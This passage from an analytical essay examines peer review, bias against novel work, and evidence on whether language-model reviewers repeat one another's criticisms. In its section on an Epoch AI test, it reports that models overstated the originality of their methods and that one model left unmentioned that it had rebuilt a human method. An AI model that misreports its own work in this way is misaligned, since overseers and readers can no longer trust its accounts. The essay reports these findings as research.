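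Missing papers may also have distorted the journal study. Teplitskiy and colleagues could measure novelty only for manuscripts that some journal eventually published, and about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing from their data. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 conventional papers and accepts 30 of each. If 30 of the rejected novel papers and 50 of the rejected conventional ones later appear elsewhere, the data will show 30 acceptances among 60 novel papers and 30 among 80 conventional ones. The journal will seem to accept 50% of novel work and 38% of conventional work, although it treated them equally. Teplitskiy and colleagues did check 2,778 *Cell* submissions using the reference lists in the original manuscripts, and novelty still predicted acceptance. But those papers had all been published too, so the check also leaves out rejected papers that never were.

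The case against human reviewers is therefore strongest for grant proposals and for papers that are entirely unfamiliar, but it is weak for peer review in general.

### When two committees read the same papers

Human reviewers are also inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021), according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study of model reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

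If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, the second would have rejected 75% of the first one's choices, compared with none if they had agreed perfectly. On this scale, real committees are about a third of the way from a lottery to perfect agreement.

Inconsistent reviewing is a fault for most authors, but it could help researchers with unusual work, who may get sympathetic reviewers at the next venue. Whether it does depends on how reviewers score unusual work on average. Suppose two papers each deserve a score of 7.5 and a venue accepts papers averaging at least 7. Reviewers score the conventional paper fairly on average but take a point off the unusual one. Individual scores also vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.7, the figure Boudreau and colleagues found after removing consistent differences between proposals and between evaluators.

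| Reviewers per paper | Chance of acceptance, fairly scored paper | Chance of acceptance, underrated paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% |
| 14 | 86% | 14% |

Adding reviewers averages out the luck in scoring. This helps good papers that reviewers score fairly on average, but hurts underrated ones, which need luck to be accepted. Randomness therefore helps good unusual work only when reviewers are biased against it, and even then it also helps weak papers. Scores for unusual work don't seem to vary more than scores for other work, either. Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for novel proposals, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found no more disagreement over novel manuscripts.

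Removing the one-point penalty would do far more. With three reviewers, it would raise the underrated paper's chance of acceptance from 31% to 69%, without keeping bad reviewing just because it sometimes accepts such papers by accident.

### What models might add

Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega (2026), in *AI as a Tool to Counteract Anti-Innovative Scientific Systems*, argue that models could reduce this kind of penalty if designed to do so. A model doesn't get tired and has no career to protect. Fatigue is a plausible problem at a conference where many people review because they have to. The benefit of removing rivalry is less certain, since neither the grant experiment nor the journal study found signs that reviewers were protecting their own research areas.

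A model's breadth of knowledge may matter more. A paper that joins two fields often goes to reviewers who each know only one of them, and the journals' less favorable treatment of papers with wide-ranging references suggests that such work suffers. A model is trained on text from both fields, often in several languages. Scientific American describes how the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to look for forgotten solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős. After one success, they found published solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11. Specialists had listed these problems as open. A model used as a reviewer could similarly show an editor that a strange-looking method has a respectable history in another field, though it would also reveal that some results presented as new were already known.

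People can also tell a model what to look for. Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega propose separate scores for soundness, originality, links between fields and long-term potential. An editor could then see that a paper with incomplete evidence contains a highly original idea, and treat it as a risk worth considering. An ordinary review might hide this behind a single low recommendation. Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega would leave the decision to people and use models to point out work that people might overlook. Models could also suggest reviewers from outside an editor's usual circle.

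Boudreau and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, which is to give evaluators a statistic showing how novel each proposal is, so that they at least know when their instincts are least reliable. Others have proposed measuring how unlikely a paper's text is according to a language model. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that a score based on rare keyword pairs is too easy to game. An applicant could create a dozen new pairs by adding an irrelevant technique to a routine proposal. The objection is serious if funding depends on the score, but less so if evaluators only use it as a cue to read carefully.

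Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega also want to train models on rejected papers that later proved influential. The training data would also need many papers that deserved rejection, or a model might learn to treat rejection itself as a sign of promise. The larger danger, which they acknowledge, is that a model trained mostly on prominent journals and citation networks could reproduce those journals' conservatism on a much larger scale. Their article is a proposal and reports no trial.

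### Whether models only recombine the familiar

Recent mathematics is the best test of whether a program trained on existing text can only recombine what it has read, a common reason for doubting that models can recognize real originality. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

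Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. Most of the others were general proofs. These successes would be less impressive if they came mainly from searching for counterexamples, where persistence can replace insight.

The proofs do reuse known techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses to OpenAI's release, Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The trick appeared in the solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as possible, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who come to understand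 the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers will find many more uses for them. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, this had already happened once, when people took only a week to adapt the technique from an earlier OpenAI result and disprove another major conjecture.

The objection that models only recombine known ideas is therefore weak, at least in mathematics. Atypicality measures surprising combinations of known ideas, and much of the human work that people admire consists almost entirely of such combinations. These results are weaker evidence that models can replace a field's basic concepts, which is closer to what the disruption index is meant to measure.

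The success rate is also lower than the headlines suggest. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that people announce AI's successes but not its failures. They gave five models the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. The best model solved 3%, and the other four solved none. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%.

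Outside mathematics, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method for training other models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, with no internet access. It compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after corrections that included one for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

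Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. Their write-ups also overstated how original their methods were and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had evidently seen the human method in its training data. It scored highest by rebuilding part of that method, which its write-up never mentioned. The test compared the models against only one paper, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement. But part of a reviewer's job is to recognize old methods under new names, and the models' reports made that harder.

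### Why solving a problem differs from judging a paper

The contrast between mathematics and the Epoch AI test is probably partly due to mathematical results being easier to check. A proof checker accepts or rejects every step, so a model can fail many times without wasting the reader's time. In machine learning, a useless method can look good after a lucky run.

A reviewer's judgment of an unusual paper is harder to check than a mathematical proof. OpenAI's model could fail on nine problems out of ten and still produce a historic result, because mathematicians keep the successes and ignore the rest. A reviewer who was right about only one unusual paper in ten would do more harm than good, because no test would identify the one correct judgment. Evidence might take ten years to appear, or never appear if the rejection ended the project.

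Correctness may also have little to do with what makes a paper important. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes an unpublished preprint that contains his "brightest mathematical idea". Its real innovation was a pair of definitions, which later appeared in a 700-page book by other routes. A proof checker could confirm the preprint's theorem, but it could not determine that the definitions mattered more. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that mathematicians choose a problem as part of a broader program, which current models lack. A reviewer needs some sense of where a field could go before they can see why an odd definition might be worth having.

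Models can still help unusual work by making it easier to check. If Gross and Bergstrom are right, evidence overcomes a fair reviewer's skepticism, but the researchers who most need to overcome it are often those whose work no expert will spend a month checking. An unknown mathematician with a strange theorem can now submit a computer-checked proof. Reviewers still have to decide whether the theorem is important, but they no longer have to wonder whether it is true.

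## The view that incentives and volume matter more than the models

Reviewers need time to decide whether a strange result is important, and many have less of it than they used to. People who hold this view think the shortage harms unusual work more than the models' biases do. Researchers were rewarded for publishing many safe papers long before language models existed, and the models have made such papers easier to write. On this view, the same model could help or harm new ideas, depending on what universities reward and which tasks researchers give it.

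### What universities and funders reward

Requarth (2026) writes in *AI won’t fix a broken system* that careers in science depend on papers, grants and citations because these are easy to count. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, approves around 19% of grant applications, so researchers always need to be working on another paper and another proposal. Those without a permanent post have only a few years to earn one, and can't spend them on an idea that may fail. In a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center, 69% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that projects with quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. ChatGPT appeared seven years later, so language models can't have caused the pressure for quick results.

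In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that language models could worsen a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers grows exponentially while progress fails to keep up. A tool that helps each scientist produce more may therefore do little for science as a whole. Requarth borrows their comparison with a highway, where extra lanes don't help if a tollbooth is causing the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan call AI "an unhealthy shock to science" so far, because it has strained processes that adapt slowly.

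They wrote this in July 2025, before AI helped solve dozens of open problems in mathematics. Those results are clearly progress, so the paradox doesn't hold everywhere. It is more plausible in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good paper from one that only looks good.

### From cheaper writing to quicker judgments

When papers take less time to write, authors submit more of them. Kim and colleagues report that submissions to ICML, a machine learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, rose from 3,182 to 6,730. Machine learning also attracted many new researchers in those years, so language models do not account for all of the growth. An influx of researchers is a weaker explanation in theoretical computer science, where submissions to two conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in a single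 year, according to the program committee of STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing.

Reviewers' time doesn't grow as easily as the number of submissions. A conference that requires its authors to review can keep up when more people submit papers, but when the same people each submit more papers, everyone has more to review. At ICLR, the average paper now gets fewer reviews than it did a year ago. Workload was a common reason reviewers at ICML 2026 used models in ways the conference had forbidden.

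A reviewer in a hurry has to rely on quick signs of quality, such as a standard method, a well-known problem or a famous author. Good prose used to be another such sign. Requarth cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues which found that model-assisted papers with more complex writing were less likely to be published, the reverse of the historical pattern. If fluent writing no longer shows that an author took care, reviewers may give more weight to the other signs, which an unusual paper by an unknown author mostly lacks.

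Volume alone could keep good unusual papers from reaching reviewers. Suppose a journal receives 100 unusual papers, 20 of them good. An editor who reads quickly passes on 80% of the good ones and 30% of the weak ones, so reviewers get 16 good papers and 24 weak ones. Now 100 more weak papers arrive. At the same rates, the editor passes on 16 good papers and 54 weak ones, but the reviewers still have time for only 40. If the editor picks 40 of the 70 at random, about nine good papers reach a reviewer instead of 16.

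Quick reading works better on conventional papers. If it lets through only 5% of the weak ones, the same increase in weak papers cuts the number of good conventional papers under review from 16 to about 13. The editor in this example has more trouble telling whether unusual work is good, but doesn't dislike it. The number of good unusual papers under review would fall less if the additional weak papers all looked conventional.

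The argument's weakest claim is that hurried reviewers favor familiar work, which neither Requarth nor Kapoor and Narayanan tested. Teplitskiy and colleagues' study of journals gives some reason to doubt it, because the preference for novelty they found came mainly from editors, who see far more papers than any one reviewer does.

### More papers at a management journal

The most detailed evidence on volume comes from the editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They used Pangram to estimate how much of each text a model had written, but tested only the abstract for most submissions.

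The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its release. The makeup of the submissions is better evidence of that effect, since the number with little or no model-generated text fell while every group with more of it grew. The table covers submissions made after ChatGPT's release.

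| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Authors who used a model lightly did as well as those who hardly used one, while heavy users did much worse. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted rejection. Authors with weaker papers may use models more, which would fit the third view because the difference in outcomes would then come from who uses the models and why.

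Gartenberg and colleagues also tested the role of incentives directly. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their articles in a list of leading journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals, presumably because they rewarded it. The researchers matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had published about as much before 2005 but responded less to the ranking.

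After ChatGPT's release, the responsive schools increased their submissions by about 0.1 a month more than the others, or roughly one extra paper per school each year. All of the difference came from papers with AI scores above 15%. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference fell to 0.07 a month.

This is good evidence that incentives affect how much people use the models to produce papers, but weaker evidence that incentives lower quality. The evidence on quality is weaker because about 60% of the difference came from papers scoring 15–30%, which editors liked as much as papers with hardly any model text. Gartenberg and colleagues also warn that their measure of incentives is noisy.

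The journal coped by increasing its deputy editors from six to 11 and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. This kept the average load from rising, though some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. A journal can therefore protect its reviewers' time for a while if enough volunteers agree to help.

Gartenberg and colleagues found that newcomers to the field were among the most likely to write with a model, though they did not measure how unusual the manuscripts were. A newcomer with a strange but good idea may therefore submit a paper that looks, at a glance, like the ones editors have learned to reject.

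They also propose changes beyond the journal. They want universities to read a candidate's papers instead of counting them, and journals to consider fees that rise with the number of papers an author has under review. They want editors and reviewers to say clearly that they want ambitious work, even when it is messier than usual. Lamar Pierce, the editor-in-chief, goes further in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, saying that science should redesign its evaluation system from scratch.

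### The cap at arXiv

Other institutions have begun to limit volume directly. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv, the largest preprint server, has limited each person to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. The Chinese technology reporter 闻乐 (2026) reports that arXiv also complained of "salami papers", in which authors split one study into several papers.

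Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month of data is too little to show that the cap failed, since the total might have been higher without it. But the cap limits each author's submissions, not the total, and about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could match the record.

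The cap also restricts lone authors more than large collaborations. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so collaborators can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. A researcher working alone has only one allowance, and rejected papers count toward it, so a strange paper that moderators turn down uses up half of the month's allowance. This will rarely matter to someone who spends years on one unusual idea, but it matters more to people who use AI to move quickly between questions. Avasthi (2026) objects on their behalf that volunteer moderators' time now limits how much science enters the record.

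An earlier arXiv rule may do more to restrict unconventional arguments. In 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless they had passed peer review elsewhere, though The Decoder notes that moderators had always had discretion over whether to accept them. Ordinary research papers are exempt, but a computer scientist whose essay attacks the field's assumptions now needs reviewers' approval to post it on arXiv.

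### Names and videos at STOC

STOC chose different rules for its 2027 conference. The committee's main worry is that people can now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem or the solution. Each author may therefore appear on at most five submissions, which the organizers post publicly with the authors' names. An author must also record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. STOC will consider exceptions if authors give a reason.

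The previous two STOC conferences each drew about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list has 1,665. The five-paper limit should rarely affect outsiders, who seldom have that many papers to submit. It may leave reviewers more time for everyone else's papers if it keeps prolific groups from submitting even more.

The committee supports named submissions, arguing that authors should stand behind their papers and that names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. But names also expose authors to prestige bias. An unknown author with a surprising proof may get less patience than a famous one, especially from reviewers watching for people who don't understand their own results.

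The video could help that author. Twenty minutes is enough to explain why an odd question is worth asking, and reviewers will ignore production quality. But they don't have to watch it, and STOC lets them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Some people with excellent ideas explain them badly. Speaking in a foreign language may make this harder, and *Organization Science* already rejected papers without review at a much higher rate when the whole team was based outside English-speaking countries.

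### Dividing the work between people and models

STOC also allows reviewers to use language models to check proofs and search for earlier work, but asks them to judge the paper themselves. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide the work similarly. They describe AI as a tool for searching large numbers of possible combinations, and treat human judgment as indispensable for forming new explanations and weighing trade-offs, particularly where data are scarce. They assume this division in their model, and the recent proofs in mathematics suggest that the boundary is moving. Still, leaving the verdict to a language model would be riskiest in a new area with little earlier work to learn from.

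If submissions keep rising, a reviewer who no longer spends a day checking a proof may have to spend that day on the next paper instead of thinking about why the theorem matters.

### What incentives don't explain

Supporters of the first view can accept most of this and still object that incentives don't explain why different models make the same choices on the same material. Larger models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes on test questions, where academic career incentives don't apply. Baumann and colleagues' model reviewers also agreed with one another far more than they did with people.

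Gartenberg and colleagues' own data support the objection. They compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for what each reviewer usually emphasizes. Reviews with more model text focused more on theory and less on data, by about a quarter of a standard deviation each. Reviews written mostly by models also covered a narrower range of topics than human reviews. Reviewers may use models for papers they have only skimmed, which could account for some of the difference, but haste doesn't obviously explain a shift toward theory.

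At this journal, however, manuscripts whose reviews contained more model text were about as likely to be rejected as others, possibly because editors relied on their own judgment or on the other reviews. The estimate is imprecise, and fully generated reviews could plausibly have lowered the chance of rejection by 9 percentage points or raised it by 15.

Incentives and shared errors can also make each other worse. In the four-venue example, the unusual paper had a 63% chance of being accepted by at least one venue when each venue had a 50% chance of relying on the shared judgment. If overwork raised the chance of relying on it to 90%, the paper's chance of acceptance would fall to 38% without any change in the model.

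## Whether model-written reviews repeat one another

Editors ask several people to review a paper partly because each will miss something. If language models lead reviewers to the same few faults, as the critics of shared models expect, an author may learn little more from three reviews than from one. To test this, researchers need a way to decide when two reviews make the same criticism.

### Counting shared problems

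Critique overlap is the number of problems that two reviews share, divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises six problems, another raises eight, and two problems appear in both, the overlap is 2/6, or 33%. A short review scores 100% if a longer one contains all its points, even when the longer one adds many more. Overlap can also rise simply because reviews get shorter, so it needs checking against the raw counts of problems.

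A cruder method is to compare text embeddings of whole reviews. Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers assess 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews. The models also reused phrases across papers. Claude used "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

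The difference was much smaller among reviews that ICLR actually received. Fully generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference may have been smaller because some of those other reviews were model-assisted and because real reviewers don't all give a model the same instructions. According to Gusev, *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that generated reviews were more alike than human ones.

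Two reviews can use similar wording but raise different problems. "How does the method handle missing data?" and "How does the method handle noisy labels?" are nearly the same sentence, but answering them takes different experiments. Gusev measured both the similarity of reviews' embeddings and the overlap in the problems they raised at ICLR. The embeddings of reviews of the same paper had been growing more alike since 2020, before ChatGPT, but their similarity barely changed between the 2026 and 2027 conferences. The overlap in problems raised increased most between those two conferences.

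To measure how much the reviews repeated one another, Gusev had a model, GPT-6 Luna, read each review separately and list every problem that the authors could answer with one fix or one reply, with a quotation from the review for each. In a separate step, Gusev gave Luna only the lists for one paper and had it group the problems that the same fix would answer. Two complaints about the same missing comparison counted as shared even if their wording differed, while complaints about different missing comparisons were counted separately.

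In the listing step, Luna found 96.7% of 1,930 criticisms that researchers had marked by hand in an earlier set of reviews. Nobody has checked the grouping step by hand. Gusev compared Luna's matches with those chosen by a majority vote of three other models. The vote confirmed 84% of Luna's matches, and Luna found 78% of the vote's matches. When Gusev mixed reviews of unrelated ICLR papers, the overlap was 0.2% or less, so Luna wasn't matching problems indiscriminately. All four models could still be wrong in the same way about what counts as the same problem.

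### The jump at ICLR

Between ICLR 2026 and ICLR 2027, critique overlap rose from 12.0% to 21.3%. Gusev took both sets of reviews from the discussion phase, before reviewers had finished revising them, so the two years are comparable. (The figures for earlier years come from final reviews.)

| Average at ICLR | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique overlap between two reviews | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
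| Problems that two reviews share | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Distinct problems in three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Overlap rose from 11.1% to 20.6% even when Gusev counted only problems where the reviewer named something specific, such as a table or a dataset, so the rise did not come from vague complaints that would fit any paper. Shorter lists can't explain it either, because reviews did not get shorter.

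But authors lost less than a near doubling suggests. Together, three reviews contained about one fewer distinct problem, out of 20, than the year before, and most of what a third reviewer wrote was still new. Authors probably lost more from the drop in the number of reviews. The average paper received 0.8 fewer reviews than the year before, and if each extra review adds about five new problems, its authors would have missed about four.

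ICLR also changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical" strengths and weaknesses. This may have led reviewers to concentrate on the same large faults, and Gusev's tests of the form don't cover this change. Overlap rose less at other venues. Among reviews of accepted ICML papers, it went from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026, and at NeurIPS it went from 8.0% in 2024 to 9.1% in 2025. In 2026, overlap was 5.8 percentage points above its 2019–23 average at the F1000 journals and 2.5 points above it at the PLOS journals. At *BMC Medicine*, it had not risen by 2025.

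### Flagged and unflagged reviews of the same paper

Some papers have a fault so obvious that every reviewer mentions it. To keep such papers from distorting the results, Gusev compared reviews of the same paper, using only papers with at least two reviews flagged by the MELD detector and at least two unflagged. At ICLR, pairs of flagged reviews overlapped more than pairs of unflagged reviews, by 3.0 points in 2024–25 and 4.5 points in 2026–27. The gap was 4.7 points at NeurIPS and 4.0 at ICML. A regression that can also use papers with only three reviews gives a gap of 5.4 points for the journals and 7.7 for the latest ICLR period.

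Reviews might be easier to match when the same model wrote their prose. Gusev tested this by having Luna rewrite two old human reviews for each of 600 ICLR papers. Polishing the language raised the overlap between the reviews by 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9 points, so style can explain only a small part of the gap.

The detector might also be flagging people who write predictable reviews with or without a model. If so, a gap in overlap should also appear in reviews written before ChatGPT existed. Gusev lowered MELD's threshold until it flagged 45% of the reviews from ICLR 2020 to 2023 and repeated the comparison. The highest-scoring reviews overlapped 3.3 points less than the others in 2020 and about as much as the others in 2023. Using GigaCheck's flags instead of MELD's gave gaps of 2.2 and 5.4 points for the two later ICLR periods.

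Overlap between reviews that MELD did not flag also rose, from 10.8% in 2026 to 14.5% in 2027. That is a rise of 3.7 points, compared with 9.3 points across all pairs of reviews. The 5.6-point difference is associated with flagged reviews.

Gusev warns against concluding that models caused 5.6 points of the rise and something else caused the other 3.7. Models may be responsible for some of the 3.7 points, because detectors miss a model's criticisms when a person rewords them. Models may also have caused less than 5.6 points, because people in a hurry may be more likely to use a model and might have made the same obvious criticisms without one. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers.

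Most of the rise in overlap came from flagged reviews growing more alike, along with a smaller change in the others. Growth in the number of flagged reviews accounts for little of it. The share of pairs in which both reviews were flagged went from 21% to 40%, but overlap within those pairs also rose, from 14.1% to 27.5%. If the mix of flagged and unflagged reviews had stayed as it was in 2026, overall overlap would still have reached about 18.9%. Reviewers may have begun to rely on models for the criticisms themselves as well as the wording, or the models may have changed.

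### Three models beside human experts

In reviews from a real conference, it is unclear who used a model and for what. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the model reviews themselves. They gave 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could also read the supplementary files and code and search the web. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from the model reviews and the journals' human reviews.

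Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted a match when both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The match rate was 21% between two models, 3% between two human reviewers, and 5% between a model and a human. There were too many pairs to check by hand, so another model judged them. Its judgments had agreed with people's on 92.7% of a sample of 164.

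These percentages can't be compared with Gusev's because they have different denominators. Two reviews that list six and eight problems form 6 × 8 = 48 pairs of problems. If the reviews share two problems, 2/48, or 4%, of the pairs match, but the critique overlap is 2/6, or 33%. Gusev also split criticisms more finely and studied different fields, using signed and anonymous reviews that people had submitted with whatever help they chose.

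Differences in list length also exaggerate the gap between models and people in Kim and colleagues' figures. The models could raise at most five criticisms and averaged about four, whereas human reviewers averaged about nine. Two lists of four that agree on every point match on 4 of 16 possible pairs, or 25%, while two lists of nine that agree on every point match on only 9 of 81, or 11%. Relative to these maximums, the models agreed roughly three times as much as the people did, rather than seven times. The five-criticism cap probably also made the models list their most obvious concerns, on which they were most likely to agree.

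Adding one model to a human panel, however, brings hardly more repetition than adding another person. On average, a second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and a model raised 27.1% of them. Of the models' criticisms, 26% were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these to be correct. Three models together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human reviewer criticized, but made only 46% of the same reviewer's criticisms, often objecting to something else in the same part.

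### What newer models criticize

Newer models look for different faults than the models in that study did. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to review papers from four conferences. On ICLR 2027 papers, 62% of the weaknesses that the models raised involved the appendix, the supplementary material after the main text, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024. Most of the models' points drew on both the appendix and the main text, such as when a setting in an appendix table contradicts an equation, and only 14% concerned the appendix alone.

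Reviews submitted to ICLR also increasingly cite weaknesses related to the appendix. These made up 6.1% of all weaknesses in reviews written in 2024, 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. GPT-5 drew on the appendix for fewer than 30% of the weaknesses it listed, compared with 60–70% for newer GPT models, so the latest rise fits the arrival of newer models. It also coincides with the jump in critique overlap. Two models that check every table against every claim may find the same mismatch, whereas reviewers who read the main text and skim the rest will notice different things.

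That explanation is plausible, but Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure whether reviews of the same paper made the same criticisms of its appendix. A long appendix contains many small faults, so different reviews could also criticize different ones. The researchers chose only papers with long appendices and didn't judge whether the criticisms were right.

They also found that human reviewers often criticized a paper's opening pages, where authors explain the problem and why it matters, but models almost never did. Gusev found a similar change in subject matter at ICLR. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% of all problems raised in 2020–22 to 10% in 2027, while requests for more statistical rigor rose from 2% to 7%.

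The criticisms a model makes can change within months, when a new version is released. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave ICLR 2027 submissions to twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, commented on novelty in 18% of its reviews. Later Claude models did so in 46% to 83% of theirs, and GPT and Gemini models in at most 21%. Reviewers who use different models may therefore repeat one another less than reviewers who all use the latest version of the same model.

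The verdicts changed even more between versions. Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to 62% of 183 randomly chosen submissions. Opus 5.5, released seven months later, gave them to 10%, and no paper moved from the rejecting side to the accepting side. The share fell similarly between two versions of Google's Gemini. If many reviewers at a conference used the same product, an update could lower thousands of scores in one season without any change in the papers.

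Yet the two Claude versions ranked papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57 submissions. A paper resubmitted after a model update may get a very different score but still rank about the same against other papers. A new version therefore gives a less independent second opinion than the change in scores suggests.

### Whether agreement means correctness

Defenders of model reviews can argue that the models agree because the faults are real. If a proof has a gap, three good reviewers should all find it, and the author has no reason to want their reviews to differ. Fewer distinct criticisms could even be an improvement if the missing ones were wrong.

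Agreement between reviewers is stronger evidence when they reach their judgments independently. Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of raising a real fault and a 10% chance of raising a particular imaginary one. Two independent reviewers will both raise the real fault 25% of the time and the imaginary one 1% of the time, so their agreement is strong evidence that the fault is real. If the second reviewer always repeats the first, both will raise the real fault 50% of the time and the imaginary one 10% of the time, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than the first review alone.

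Most of the models' criticisms seem to be correct. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged 82% to 86% of each model's criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. Guo had GPT-6.1 Sol check the weaknesses that two Claude versions had listed for 30 papers, and it found support in the text for 83% to 87% of them. Guo's check relied on a model, and a correct criticism may still be unimportant.

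Agreement with a human reviewer was a poor guide to whether a model's criticism was correct. Kim and colleagues found that 84.4% of the model criticisms that a human had also raised were correct, against 81.8% of those that no human had raised, a difference that could be due to chance. The shared criticisms were somewhat more likely to be highly significant (63.5%, against 57.6%). Discarding every point that only one reviewer raised would therefore remove many good ones. These figures cover agreement between models and people, so they don't show how informative agreement between two models is.

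The scientists' comments suggest where models are likely to make the same mistakes. They complained most often that the models didn't know what a field treats as normal. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. An expert replied that the collaboration keeps such material inside CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that nobody expects the authors to release it. The models also tended to demand too much, and sometimes said that a paper lacked something it contained. If several models apply the same general standard to a specialized field, their agreement may reflect that standard more than the paper.

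Evidence on review scores is mixed. Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received both human and generated reviews. The average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average generated score and 50% for guessing. But the area chairs saw the scores before making their decisions and may have discounted reviews that looked generated, so the gap is weak evidence that the human scores were more accurate.

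Guo got a more favorable result with newer models. On 99 submissions to ICLR 2027, Claude Opus 5.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average score of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human's scores. The uncertainty is just large enough that the true difference could be zero, but the result suggests that recent models recognize much of what people mean by a good paper.

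The models are worse at using the whole scale. In Guo's study, twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 out of 4 in 473 of 475 reviews. Four leading models reviewed 12 award-winning papers without recognizing them, and six of the papers received a 1 or a 2 from all four. Two of these models gave nearly every paper a 2, so a committee that saw only the scores might mistake four low scores for a firm consensus against a paper.

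### Mixed panels and teams of agents

The simplest remedy is to use one model alongside human reviewers. Averaging Kim and colleagues' figures over the three possible pairs in a panel of three reviewers shows how repetition would grow as models replaced people.

| Panel of three | Average share of matching criticism pairs |
|---|---|
| Three humans | 3.4% |
| Two humans and one model | 4.5% |
| One human and two models | 10.4% |
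| Three models | 20.9% |

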